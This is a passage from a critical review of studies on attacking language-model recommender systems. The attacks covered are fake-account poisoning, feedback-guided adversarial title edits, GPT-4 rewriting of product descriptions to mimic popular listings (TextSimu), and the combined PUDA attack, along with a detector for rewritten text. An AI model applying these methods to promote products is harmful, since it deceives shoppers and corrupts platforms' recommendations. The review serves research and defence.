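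This problem affects title edits less because they don't change the model's weights. The scores of other products hardly change, so a higher probability for the target means its score has risen relative to theirs. TextFooler raised the target's probability in all six cases, by 7 to 19 points.

Both models were weak recommenders even before they were attacked. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a product the user wanted above one the user did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.56 and 0.59 without poisoning. All 24 fake-user attacks lowered this figure. In the worst case, the Random attack on TALLRec with Sports, AUC fell from 0.585 to 0.536, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The fake accounts seldom promoted their targets reliably, but they did make recommendations worse for ordinary users, and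 using a language model gave no obvious protection against that.

### The edits that worked needed the recommender's feedback

The remaining two editing methods require no access to the recommender, so an ordinary seller could easily use them. One adds words such as "great" or "perfect" to the end of the title. The other uses GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to make the title more attractive to customers.

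Neither helped much on fine-tuned RecFormer. The table shows exposure in per cent and the average number of queries each method used per title on Toys.

| Edit | Queries (Toys) | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.261 | 0.432 | 0.429 |
| Positive words | 0 | 0.219 | 0.390 | 0.407 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | 0 | 0.263 | 0.356 | 0.392 |
| DeepWordBug | 34 | 0.835 | 1.348 | 1.268 |
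| PuncAttack | 41 | 0.932 | 1.270 | 1.214 |
| TextFooler | 87 | 1.074 | 1.886 | 1.725 |
| BertAttack | 117 | 1.111 | 1.949 | 1.381 |

Positive words lowered exposure on all three datasets, and GPT-3.5's rewrites lowered it on two. Typing errors worked far better than positive words. The four successful methods work because they try many versions of a title and keep the one the recommender scores highest.

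TALLRec gave similar results. GPT-3.5's rewrites raised TALLRec's probabilities by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while TextFooler raised them by 7 to 16. The preprint doesn't give the corresponding figures for CoLLM, because its table of title edits against CoLLM repeats the P5 table line for line. The numbers almost certainly belong to P5, since the clean probabilities (35%, 8% and 26%) don't match CoLLM's in the comparison with fake accounts. The rewrites raised P5's probability by up to 2 points on two datasets and lowered it slightly on the third. TextFooler raised it by 8 points on Sports, 17 on Beauty and 26 on Toys.

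Each query in these experiments also involved many users. To judge a candidate title, Zhang and colleagues computed the target's average exposure over a random 10% of users, or roughly 1,900 people on Toys. TextFooler made 87 queries per title, so editing one product took the equivalent of nearly 170,000 recommendation lists. A seller can see her own recommendations but not those of 1,900 strangers, and on a live site she might have to wait for the platform to process each new title.

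The fake accounts got no such feedback. Random and Bandwagon follow fixed recipes, and Leg-UP tunes its accounts against a stand-in model, which was presumably ID-based because RecAD supplies only ID-based models to attack. The comparison is therefore between fake accounts made without any response from the victim model and titles that had dozens of attempts against it. Among the attacks made without feedback, fake accounts and title edits did about equally badly against RecFormer.

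The study did not test fake accounts that were repeatedly adjusted according to how a language-model recommender responded to them. This would take a lot of computation, because each attempt would require retraining the model. Title edits take less, because each attempt requires only a new score.

### Fine-tuning weakened the edits

Zhang and colleagues also edited titles for the original RecFormer, which had been pretrained on other data but had not been trained on these three datasets. The edits worked better on this model than on the fine-tuned one. TextFooler raised exposure on Sports by 448%, compared with 312% after fine-tuning. On Beauty the figures were 520% and 337%, and on Toys 409% and 303%. The absolute gain on Toys was 1.8 percentage points before fine-tuning and 1.3 after.

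On Sports and Beauty, the other three search methods also became less effective after fine-tuning. On Toys, however, PuncAttack and BertAttack raised exposure about as much after fine-tuning as before, so the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the attack and the data. Fine-tuned RecFormer was still far from safe, since TextFooler quadrupled exposure.

One possible explanation is that training on the platform's clicks teaches the model which differences between titles matter to these shoppers, so a strange word has less influence. The original model has only general knowledge of language and products. The fine-tuned model was also far more accurate (NDCG@10 on Beauty rose from 0.013 to 0.030), and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of higher accuracy from other effects of fine-tuning.

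Both models were trained on clean data, so the result does not show whether pretrained knowledge reduces the effect of poisoned data. It does suggest a tradeoff for platforms. Leaving the language model without further training keeps fake accounts out of its training data, but in this study that version was also easier to manipulate with an edited title.

### Edits for the wrong model backfired

An attacker who cannot query the real recommender might edit titles to fool a similar one and hope the edited titles also fool the real one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using TextFooler to edit titles to fool one model, then feeding the edited titles to two others.

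Titles edited for CoLLM raised TALLRec's average probability from 10.4% to 12.2% on Sports, from 15.9% to 21.1% on Beauty and from 68.0% to 72.9% on Toys. Titles edited for TALLRec raised CoLLM's average probability by 4 to 6 percentage points. Both models are built on the pretrained language model LLaMA, while RecFormer is built on Longformer. In all 12 tests between RecFormer and the LLaMA models, the edited titles did worse than the originals. For example, titles edited for TALLRec cut RecFormer's exposure on Beauty from 0.144% to 0.040%.

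Zhang and colleagues conclude that edits transfer only between models with the same backbone, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. Besides their LLaMA backbone, TALLRec and CoLLM share almost the same prompt, the same "Yes" or "No" answer format, and the same training data, while RecFormer differs in all these respects. Testing two LLaMA recommenders with different prompts, or the same prompt on two backbones, would show which similarity matters. Either way, if the seller guesses wrongly about the platform's model, her edits may push her own product down the list.

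Edits also transferred between P5's tasks, but weakly. Titles that TextFooler had edited for one recommendation task raised the probability by 8 to 26 points on that task, and by 2 to 4 points when Zhang and colleagues used them for another.

A platform can undo some edits by cleaning up titles. When GPT-3.5 corrected the spelling and wording of edited titles for the original RecFormer, exposure on Toys fell from 1.60% to 0.55% for DeepWordBug, close to the clean 0.44%, but only from 2.23% to 1.87% for TextFooler. A spelling corrector can recognise DeepWordBug's "ePople" as a mistake, but not TextFooler's "Inhabitants", which is a real word. GPT-3.5 left that word in its corrected title, "Surprising Audible Comic Park: Little Inhabitants", and the toy kept most of its extra exposure.

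### The missing ID-based model

If the same fake accounts had promoted the target items in an ID-based model on Toys, the flat RecFormer results would be good evidence that text protects a recommender. If the accounts had failed there too, RecFormer's results would more likely reflect a weak attack than a robust model.

The closest thing to this control is Wang and colleagues' own tests of RecAD, the library that generated the accounts. They ran the same four attacks on three other datasets. They don't name the recommender they attacked, but RecAD's documentation lists only three, all ID-based: matrix factorisation (the dot-product model), LightGCN and NCF. The table gives the targets' exposure in the top 50, in per cent.

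| Attack | ML-1M (films) | Yelp (local businesses) | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.97 | 3.75 | 0.03 |
| Random | 2.28 | 2.14 | 0.00 |
| Bandwagon | 2.67 | 2.57 | 5.23 |
| AUSH | 4.34 | 3.93 | 43.92 |
| Leg-UP | 2.83 | 1.62 | 22.86 |

The effect of fake accounts on ID-based recommenders depended on the dataset. On films and local businesses, three of the four attacks reduced the targets' exposure, and AUSH raised it only modestly. On Amazon games, all the attacks raised it sharply except Random, which failed on every dataset.

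The games data come from the same shop as the three datasets in Zhang and colleagues, which makes it more likely that an ID-based model would have been easier to poison there. But the games dataset has only 3,179 users, and its target items started with almost no exposure. Wang and colleagues also don't state how many fake accounts or target items they used. The comparison gives some support to the idea that text helps a recommender resist poisoning, but the studies aren't matched closely enough to settle it.

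The missing ID-based control matters less for title edits, because they would not have changed an ID-based model's scores. Zhang and colleagues are right that reading text exposes a recommender to a kind of attack that ID-based recommenders don't face.

### A hundred accounts shared among 1,190 targets

The number of targets may be the most serious problem with the fake-user results. With 100 accounts and 1,190 targets on Toys, each account would have to click about twelve targets for every target to receive one fake click. If each account promoted a single target, at least 1,090 targets received no fake clicks but were still included in the average. By contrast, in Lin and colleagues' experiments on ID-based models, 50 accounts all promoted the same item.

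Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they divided the accounts among the targets, and neither does the documentation for *RecAD*. They seem more likely to have shared the accounts, or attacked only a sample of the targets, than to have generated a separate set of 100 accounts for each target and retrained RecFormer every time. Retraining for each target would have required about 1,190 rounds of training for each attack on Toys alone.

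Sharing the accounts among targets could hide a real effect. If each of the 100 accounts promoted a different toy, and each of those toys gained 0.15 percentage points, about a third of its original exposure, the average gain over all 1,190 targets would be 0.013 points. Zhang and colleagues reported almost the same gain, 0.012 points, for Bandwagon on Toys. The true effect per account could therefore be substantial or nil.

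Targets that share one retrained model also compete with each other for places in users' lists. Each list has 50 places, so the targets' average exposure could not exceed 4.2% even if they filled every list. This limit probably didn't apply to the edited titles. If all the new titles were live at once, TextFooler's average of 1.725% would mean that targets took up about 20 of the 50 places, compared with 5 before. It's hard to see how accuracy could then have stayed within 1% of its clean value, as it did on Toys. More likely, Zhang and colleagues measured each edited title's exposure with the other titles unchanged. In that case, no edited title had to compete with another, while the fake accounts may have had to promote more than a thousand products at once.

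## Two text-only recommenders that fake users moved and small word changes did not

In September 2024, a month after Zhang and colleagues presented their results, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) posted *LLM-Powered Text Simulation Attack Against ID-Free Recommender Systems*, the first version of *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*. It ranked the two attacks in the opposite order. In tests on Amazon's beauty products, fake accounts raised the exposure of target items in two recommenders that represent items by text alone, while TextFooler's word changes did almost nothing. The paper then proposed a third attack, which rewrites a product's whole description. The disagreement over word changes is smaller than it looks, but the one over fake accounts remains open.

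### Exposure rose with fake accounts but not with word changes

Wang and colleagues attacked MoRec and the text-only form of UniSRec. Their Beauty dataset has 13,952 users, 9,247 products and 20,663 interactions. They chose targets that the recommenders almost never recommended, and measured how often those targets appeared in the top 50 (HR@50).

Wang and colleagues created the fake accounts using the Random and Bandwagon attacks. Each account interacted with as many products as the average real user, about 1.5 in these data, so it could include the target and perhaps one other product. The target's exposure rose as the share of fake users grew. They plot the gains without giving values in the text, but write that such attacks "can greatly increase the visibility of target items".

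The word changes came from TextFooler and from TextBugger, which replaces, inserts or removes pieces of text. With TextFooler, the target products reached 0.04% of users on MoRec and 0.08% on UniSRec. With TextBugger, they reached 0.06% and 0.10%, still well below the 0.54% that the average product in this catalogue reaches. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the recommendation network, which processes the text vectors further and tends to overlook such minor changes.

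### A price limit of fourteen accounts

Wang and colleagues call these systems "almost immune to existing attacks" even though fake accounts worked, because they think creating fake accounts equal to even 0.1% of the user base is too expensive. In support, they cite a 2023 paper by Chengzhi Huang and Hui Li on attacks with a single fake user. On Beauty, 0.1% is 14 accounts making about 21 clicks in total, which would cost very little. The objection makes more sense for a shop with ten million users, where 0.1% is 10,000 accounts.

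Other researchers allow attackers from half this share to more than sixty times as much. IndirectAD used 0.05%, which would be 7 accounts in a dataset the size of Beauty. An attack that combines fake users with rewritten titles against a LLaMA recommender has a budget of 2%. Zhang and colleagues tried up to about 5%, or 700 accounts at that size, and Lin and colleagues went up to 6.4% in their smallest dataset. Most of these budgets would allow the accounts that Wang and colleagues rule out.

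Their experiments also don't test whether text makes a recommender harder to poison, because all four recommenders in the paper represent items by text alone. An ID-based control would have been easy to add, since Wang and colleagues describe MoRec as SASRec, a standard ID-based model of click sequences, with text vectors in place of ID vectors. Running SASRec on the same data with the same fake accounts would have isolated the effect of text. Without that comparison, "almost immune" describes only the resources an attack needs under one assumption about budgets.

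### TextSimu rewrites the whole description

Attacks such as TextFooler keep their changes small to escape notice, but a seller who writes her own listing has less need to. TextSimu, the attack that Wang and colleagues propose, therefore rewrites the target's whole text to resemble the descriptions of popular products. A language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) does the rewriting. It adds words that recur across popular listings, drafts versions in the voices of several invented sales experts, and merges them. In one example, the new listing for a lavender soap keeps the size, scent and ingredients but uses the vocabulary of an expensive French brand, including the phrase "silky, elegant touch". The attacker needs no fake accounts and no access to the recommender.

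For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues added two recommenders, RecFormer and ZESRec. ZESRec uses item descriptions instead of IDs so that it can work on a new catalogue. They also added two larger Amazon datasets, Instrument (77,031 products) and Office (202,514 products). The targets came from the least popular 90% of products.

The table shows the targets' exposure in the top 50, in per cent. "Copied text" gives the target the text of another product chosen at random. "Guided word edits" are Wang and colleagues' rerun of Zhang and colleagues' attack, which tries many changes and keeps those that raise the target. The "tuned rewriter" is a language model that Oh and colleagues fine-tuned to write promotional text.

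| Dataset | Recommender | TextFooler | Copied text | Guided word edits | Tuned rewriter | TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | MoRec | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 2.64 |
| Beauty | ZESRec | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 3.56 |
| Beauty | UniSRec | 0.08 | 0.46 | 1.03 | 3.14 | 7.03 |
| Beauty | RecFormer | 0.12 | 0.64 | 2.94 | 5.88 | 9.13 |
| Instrument | MoRec | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
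| Instrument | ZESRec | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 2.54 |
| Instrument | UniSRec | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2.13 | 5.05 |
| Instrument | RecFormer | – | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.45 | 6.53 |
| Office | MoRec | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Office | ZESRec | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Office | UniSRec | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Office | RecFormer | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.20 |

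TextSimu did best in all twelve cases. On Beauty, it took products that RecFormer had shown to almost no users and got them shown to one in eleven. On Office, the average product reaches only 0.025% of users, so even MoRec's 0.64% is about 26 times the average.

On every dataset, TextSimu worked best on RecFormer, then UniSRec, then ZESRec, then MoRec. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how much each recommender emphasizes text. They did not measure that emphasis, and since all four use only text, other differences between the models could produce the same order.

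The main comparison has no row for the clean recommender or for fake accounts alone. It therefore supports the claim that TextSimu outperforms other text attacks, but not the broader claim that it is a greater threat than existing poisoning attacks. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues added Random or Bandwagon accounts to TextSimu, which raised exposure by a further 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on Beauty and 0.03 to 0.24 points on Office. They don't state how many accounts they added.

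Full access to the recommender made TextSimu only slightly more effective. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with three smaller open models and fine-tuned each to produce text that the recommender ranked highly. Fine-tuning raised exposure by at most 1.1 percentage points. On Beauty with RecFormer, the smallest model reached 8.4% exposure without access and 8.8% with it.

Zhang and colleagues had little success on fine-tuned RecFormer when they asked GPT-3.5 only for more attractive titles, not for text modelled on popular products. Wang and colleagues argue that a general request for more appealing text is too weak because the language model doesn't know the system's style or its users' tastes. They report no exposure figures for such a request, so the benefit of imitating popular products is plausible but unmeasured.

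They also built a detector that cuts a description in two, has a language model complete the first part, and compares the completion with the real ending. A close match suggests that a language model wrote the text. The detector also checks how much the product's exposure changes when the completion replaces the real ending. On Beauty, 95% of the texts it flagged were TextSimu's, and it caught 97% of TextSimu's texts.

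That precision would be much lower in a real catalogue. Wang and colleagues equate random guessing with 50%, which suggests that half of the test texts were malicious. If so, the detector wrongly flags about 4.6% of honest texts. In a catalogue of 10,000 products, 100 of them with rewritten text, it would catch 97 of the rewritten ones but also flag about 460 honest products. It could flag even more if honest sellers use a language model for ordinary copywriting.

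### Two different attacks called TextFooler

The two studies share a shop, a product category and one recommender, but little else in their set-ups matches.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average interactions per Beauty user | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Average interactions per Beauty product | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Targets | Random 10% of products | Unpopular products, number not given |
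| Targets' exposure before the attack | About 0.45% (RecFormer, Beauty) | Almost zero |
| Text available to edit | Title | Title, brand and description |
| When the edit happens | After training | Before training |
| Recommenders tested with fake accounts alone | RecFormer, TALLRec, CoLLM | MoRec, UniSRec |

Both studies tested TextFooler against RecFormer on Beauty, but their results are far apart. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.89% with a fine-tuned RecFormer and 2.84% with the original, while Wang and colleagues reported 0.12%. Since both used RecFormer, the choice of recommender can't explain this gap by itself.

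Feedback from the recommender probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' version kept whichever synonym raised exposure most. Wang and colleagues say their TextFooler finds the important words and replaces them with synonyms, but they do not mention checking exposure. They say TextBugger pushes a model's prediction away from the correct answer, a goal suited to fooling a classifier. There is no particular reason to expect a synonym chosen this way to promote a product.

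Wang and colleagues' table provides a partial test. The guided word edits, which used feedback, unlike TextFooler, beat it by factors of about 4 to 25 in all eleven cases with figures for both. On Beauty with RecFormer, the guided edits reached 2.94%, close to Zhang and colleagues' result for the original RecFormer. So the two studies agree fairly well about word changes when the attacker can see how the recommender responds, and TextFooler's poor results apply to an attacker who can't.

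The test doesn't clearly separate the effect of title edits from that of fake interactions. Wang and colleagues write that the 2024 attack requires fake interactions, although Zhang and colleagues' title edits did not. If Wang and colleagues added fake interactions when they reran the attack, those could account for some of the gain. Guided edits were also much weaker on MoRec and ZESRec, where they raised the Beauty targets' exposure only to about that of an average product.

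### Where the targets started

A product that almost no one sees can gain a lot of exposure in relative terms and still look unaffected. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler roughly quadrupled exposure on fine-tuned RecFormer. If one of Wang and colleagues' targets started at 0.02% exposure and quadrupled, it would reach 0.08%, still within the range they treat as minimal impact. They don't give the targets' exact exposure before the attack, so a gain of that size can't be ruled out.

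Guided word edits can still work on products that start with low exposure. Zhang and colleagues attacked the 150 most popular and the 150 least popular products in each dataset. TextFooler raised the exposure of the popular ones by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points and that of the unpopular ones by 0.5 to 1.5. The gains for unpopular products were still much larger than any that Wang and colleagues got with TextFooler. However, Zhang and colleagues chose products by popularity, not by initial exposure, and the two can differ in a recommender that scores products by their text.

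On Beauty, targets given a description copied from a random product got 0.22% to 0.64% exposure, close to the catalogue average of 0.54% and several times what TextFooler achieved. The targets' original descriptions apparently kept their exposure low, and replacing a few words did little to change that.

Text length could add to this effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned RecFormer, TextFooler changed an average of 4.5 words per Beauty title, and the new titles had a similarity of only 0.76 to the originals, where identical titles score 1. The soap text in Wang and colleagues' example has about 40 words, so the same number of substitutions would leave most of it intact. Neither group varied the length of the text, so this explanation is conjecture.

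### Retraining and frozen encoders

Retraining the recommender after the edit might also weaken its effect. A guided search finds wording that suits one set of weights, and the same wording may have a different effect once the weights change. Training also lowers the scores of items that users did not click, so if a product with new wording is rarely clicked, the recommender could learn to rank products with that wording low.

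Wang and colleagues state in their appendix that the altered text enters the training data. Their formal definition of the attack is less clear, and seems to describe training the recommender on clean data and then evaluating it on the new text. If they did retrain in every case, the 2.94% for guided edits shows that word changes can still have an effect after retraining. Neither group scored the same edited text before and after retraining, so we don't know how much difference retraining makes.

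The encoder might matter too. In Wang and colleagues' equations, a language model first computes the text vectors, and the recommender is then trained on them. This implies that the encoder is frozen, though Wang and colleagues don't say so. A frozen general-purpose encoder tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so swapping synonyms might change the scores very little.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not directly support this idea. In their tests, RecFormer was easier to manipulate before fine-tuning on the three test categories than after. But even before fine-tuning, it had learned from other recommendation data, so it is a poor stand-in for a frozen BERT encoder. A proper test would give the same edited titles to two versions of MoRec, one with a frozen encoder and one with a trained encoder.

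### Why fake accounts might have worked better on Beauty

The two studies did not test fake accounts alone on any of the same recommenders, so MoRec and UniSRec may be easier to poison than RecFormer. Wang and colleagues combined fake accounts with TextSimu against RecFormer, which raised exposure on Beauty from 9.13% to 9.83% with Random accounts and 9.87% with Bandwagon accounts. In Zhang and colleagues' test on their own Beauty data, both attacks slightly lowered exposure. The comparison is weak because a rewritten product that already reaches 9% of users may respond to extra clicks very differently from an ordinary one.

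The data could matter as much as the recommender. Both groups used a dataset called Beauty, but Zhang and colleagues kept only users and products with at least five interactions, while products in Wang and colleagues' version average 2.2. If all 14 accounts in the 0.1% attack clicked one target, they would give it more than six times as many interactions as the average product has. But on the Toys dataset, Zhang and colleagues probably shared 100 accounts among more than a thousand targets, and the average toy has about twelve genuine interactions.

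Wang and colleagues' data also contain little genuine behaviour for a sequence model to learn from. Beauty users average 1.5 interactions, so more than half of them must have only one, which gives no example of what someone chose next. Office has 567,040 interactions for 640,066 users, so either many of those users have no interactions or the published counts contain an error.

The calculation for the 14 accounts is speculative because it depends on how many targets Wang and colleagues promoted at once, which is uncertain. Copied text should give a target roughly the exposure of an average product, but on Instrument it gave 5 to 14 times that, possibly because they promoted several targets and counted a recommendation list as a hit if it contained any of them.

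Neither group tested whether sparse data or the number of targets changes the effect of fake accounts. A researcher could test this by training MoRec and SASRec on Zhang and colleagues' fuller Beauty data and aiming 100 accounts first at one product, then at a thousand. If the single product rose in both recommenders and the thousand did not, Zhang and colleagues' flat results would probably owe more to how thinly they spread the accounts than to protection from text.

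## Fake users and rewritten titles combined against a LLaMA recommender

A seller who rewrites a product's title can also buy fake accounts, and the two tactics might work better together than separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, trained a language-model recommender on data that contained both fake users and rewritten titles. They concluded that fake users "can amplify the influence of textual perturbations". Their attack, PUDA, almost tripled the exposure of unpopular beauty products, but even then fewer than one recommendation list in a thousand contained one.

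The results give some evidence that fake user histories help the attack once the titles have been rewritten. They don't show that the two changes reinforce each other, because no reported result clearly covers fake users with the original titles.

### A recommender that writes the next title

The victim is SPRec, running on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters. The model writes a title for the next item, but that title may not match any real product, so a second step compares it with the whole catalogue. This step comes from BIGRec, the recommender that SPRec extends. BIGRec uses the language model to turn text into vectors and matches the generated text to real items by similarity (*A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems*, 2023).

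An edited title can therefore help the seller by changing what the model learns to write or by moving her product closer to what the model already writes. Zhao and colleagues edited titles before training, so both effects could contribute, but they did not measure them separately.

They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. To save computation, they used SPRec's ordinary fine-tuning without self-play, the step that trains the model against its own earlier recommendations, so the experiment doesn't test whether self-play would weaken an attack.

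The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. There were 2% as many fake users as real ones, and each fake user had as many interactions as the average real user (about nine on Beauty).

| Dataset | Real users | Items | Fake users | Average item's exposure in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty (Amazon) | 40,226 | 54,542 | about 805 | 0.092% |
| Goodreads (books) | 6,031 | 4,058 | about 121 | 1.232% |
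| Steam (video games) | 29,876 | 32,094 | about 598 | 0.156% |

### How PUDA builds its titles and histories

The attacker knows neither the victim's weights nor the instruction in its prompt. PUDA has GPT-4o guess the instruction from examples of user histories and the items that came next. It then combines and alters the best guesses until they stop improving. The attacker also trains a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters as a stand-in for the victim, using 20% of the real interactions and the victim's answers to a limited number of queries.

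GPT-4o then rewrites each target's title to resemble those of two groups of items: popular ones, and unpopular ones that the stand-in still recommends often. In one example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" became "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". Under PUDA's rules for Beauty, the old and new titles should share at least 70% of their combined distinct words, but these two share about 45%. The rules allow the best available title if GPT-4o runs out of attempts.

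PUDA builds each fake history one item at a time, starting with a popular item. The candidates for the next place are the stand-in's own recommendations, the five targets and the most popular 10% of the popular group. PUDA picks the candidate c that maximises

similarity(e(history + c), e_avg)

where e(history + c) is a text vector for the history with c added, and e_avg is the average vector of real histories. Suppose adding the eyebrow pencil gives a similarity of 0.80 and adding a popular shampoo gives 0.82. The fake user then clicks the shampoo, even though the attacker wants to promote the pencil.

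Zhao and colleagues say the histories express a strong preference for the target, but this formula doesn't require a history to contain one, and they don't report how often the targets appear. If every fake user on Beauty clicked one target once, each target would gain about 161 clicks, far more than the five genuine interactions an item needed to stay in the dataset. If few of the histories contained a target, the targets could gain almost no clicks.

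### Exposure with edited titles, with and without fake users

Zhao and colleagues compared PUDA with four older ways of editing titles, testing each alone and then with Random fake users. The table shows the percentage exposure of the targets in the top 50 (HR@50).

| Titles | Beauty, no fake users | Beauty, fake users | Goodreads, no fake users | Goodreads, fake users | Steam, no fake users | Steam, fake users |
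|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0317 | – | 0.0000 | – | 0.0843 | – |
| TextFooler | 0.0159 | 0.0238 | 0.0587 | 0.0563 | 0.1055 | 0.1160 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.0318 | 0.0450 | 0.0187 | 0.0375 | 0.1266 | 0.1300 |
| PuncAttack | 0.0238 | 0.0318 | 0.0657 | 0.0552 | 0.1265 | 0.1470 |
| BertAttack | 0.0199 | 0.0238 | 0.0375 | 0.0469 | 0.0949 | 0.1213 |
| PUDA | – | 0.0927 | – | 0.0657 | – | 0.1635 |

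On Beauty, none of the four older edits raised exposure by itself, and three reduced it. TextFooler, which replaced the eyebrow pencil's brand name with the word "color", halved exposure. The same method had quadrupled exposure on RecFormer when Zhang and colleagues applied it after training. On Goodreads and Steam, all four edits raised exposure.

Adding Random fake users to edited titles raised exposure in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were TextFooler and PuncAttack on Goodreads. On Beauty, the fake users mostly made up for the exposure lost through the edits, and only DeepWordBug with fake users clearly got more exposure than the original titles.

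PUDA had the highest exposure on Beauty and Steam, but on Goodreads it only matched PuncAttack, which inserted punctuation marks and used no fake users. The comparison leaves out TextSimu, which rewrites the whole description and was the strongest text attack in Wang and colleagues' earlier tests.

### Which part of the attack did the work

Testing whether fake users and edited titles reinforce each other requires four results: neither, titles only, fake users only, and both. The table has only three, and TextFooler on Beauty shows why the missing one matters.

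| | No fake users | Random fake users |
|---|---|---|
| Original titles | 0.0317 | not reported |
| TextFooler titles | 0.0159 | 0.0238 |

The fake users added 0.0079 percentage points with TextFooler's titles. If they would add the same amount with the original titles, for a total of 0.0396%, the effects of the two attacks are additive. If they would add less, the edited titles made the fake users more effective, and if they would add more, the edits made them less effective. The published figures are compatible with all three possibilities, so "amplify" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

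Another test in the paper gives better evidence about the effect of the fake histories. Zhao and colleagues tested titles edited by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, both alone and with fake users generated by Random, Bandwagon or PUDA. They report that edits alone did worst and that PUDA's histories did best on all three datasets, while Random and Bandwagon gave modest, inconsistent gains. Because the edited titles stayed the same, these differences should come from the histories, apart from variation between training runs. Still, PUDA's histories may have done better because they were more convincing or because they contained more clicks on the targets.

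Zhao and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would combine PUDA's titles with Random fake users. In the main comparison, PUDA uses both its own titles and its own histories, while the other attacks use neither, so it's unclear how much of PUDA's lead comes from each.

They also varied the number of fake users from 0.5% to 2% of real users, and the targets' exposure rose on every dataset. They report that the targets had some exposure even with no fake users. If that includes Goodreads, the titles in this test must already have been edited, because the original titles had zero exposure there. The test would then show that more fake users increase the exposure of items with edited titles, but it again wouldn't measure the effect of fake users alone.

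One experiment might have tested the fake histories without rewritten titles. To compare methods of guessing the victim's instruction, Zhao and colleagues trained the victim on the fake histories that each method produced, but they don't say whether the targets kept their original titles. The experiment also has no run without fake histories, so it only compares different sets of them with each other.

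*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim that attacks reinforce each other, for recommenders that use images as well as text. It says that fake interactions, or edits to text or images alone, have limited effect on these systems because the data the attacker hasn't changed keeps the model's representation of the item stable. Its attack edits an item's text and image together to bring both closer to those of bestsellers in the same category, then adds the altered item to the histories of accounts the attacker controls. The attack reached an average exposure of 0.73 in the top 20, 0.52 above the best alternative. The paper's formula defines exposure as a share of genuine users, so 0.73 would mean 73% of them.

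In that attack, the text and the image reinforce each other and the histories deliver them, so we can't tell from it whether a rewritten title makes ordinary fake clicks more effective. Guan and colleagues also always put the target into the histories, unlike in PUDA, and this difference could matter a great deal.

### A few dozen recommendation lists

PUDA's relative gains are large, with exposure rising by a factor of 2.9 on Beauty and 1.9 on Steam. If the percentages cover all the real users, the Beauty targets appeared in about 37 lists, up from 13, and the Steam targets in 49, up from 25. On Goodreads, PUDA's 0.0657% would be four readers.

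The real counts may be even smaller. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many lists they checked, but nearly all the Beauty figures for the original titles and the older edits are multiples of about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. If 0.004% is one hit, the original titles had 8 hits, TextFooler had 4, TextFooler with fake users had 6 and PUDA had 23. The Steam figures mostly rise in steps of about 0.0105%, which would give the original titles 8 hits and PUDA 15 or 16.

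With so few hits, differences between the older methods mean very little. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 8 hits against 23 about once in a hundred comparisons, and a gap like the one on Steam about once in five or six. This calculation overstates the evidence for the attack because it treats hits as independent, when a single training run that happens to favour one target can put it into several users' lists at once. The paper averages its results over three runs but doesn't report how much the runs varied.

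Some of the Beauty figures are also inconsistent. NDCG@10 gives a target in first place full credit and one in tenth place 0.29, so it should be between 29% and 100% of HR@10. It is 23% for the original titles (0.0024 against 0.0105) and slightly over 100% for PUDA (0.0408 against 0.0405). Unless Zhao and colleagues calculated NDCG in an unusual way, at least one figure in each pair is wrong. Their claimed 3.9-fold improvement on Beauty relies partly on the same HR@10 figures, so the 2.9-fold rise in HR@50 is probably more reliable.

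Given the catalogue sizes, PUDA's 0.0927% on Beauty is almost exactly the exposure of an average product there, and its 0.1635% on Steam is slightly above that of an average game. On these two datasets, the attack made some of the least popular items about as visible as a typical one, which a small seller might well pay for. On Goodreads, the targets remained far below average. These comparisons assume that Zhao and colleagues averaged over the five targets. If they counted a list as a hit when it contained any of the five, the benchmark would be five times as high, and PUDA would fall well short of it on every dataset.

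### Resistance, or targets that are hard to promote

Low exposure could mean that the LLaMA recommender resists fake users, or only that the least popular items are hard to promote in any model. The study did not test an ID-based recommender on the same fake histories, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. The comparison was feasible because Gao and colleagues had already run the ID-based SASRec alongside SPRec on Goodreads and Steam.

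A loose substitute is an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They attacked SASRec to promote one item from the least popular group, using fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, half of PUDA's share. The table gives the item's top-ten exposure in per cent, including the result for the stronger version of their own attack, DDSP.

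| Dataset | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.29 |
| Sports | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5.94 |
| Toys | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 4.66 |

Random and Bandwagon also had almost no effect on SASRec, the ID-based model, so the small gains from Random fake users on the LLaMA recommender are poor evidence that language models resist poisoning.

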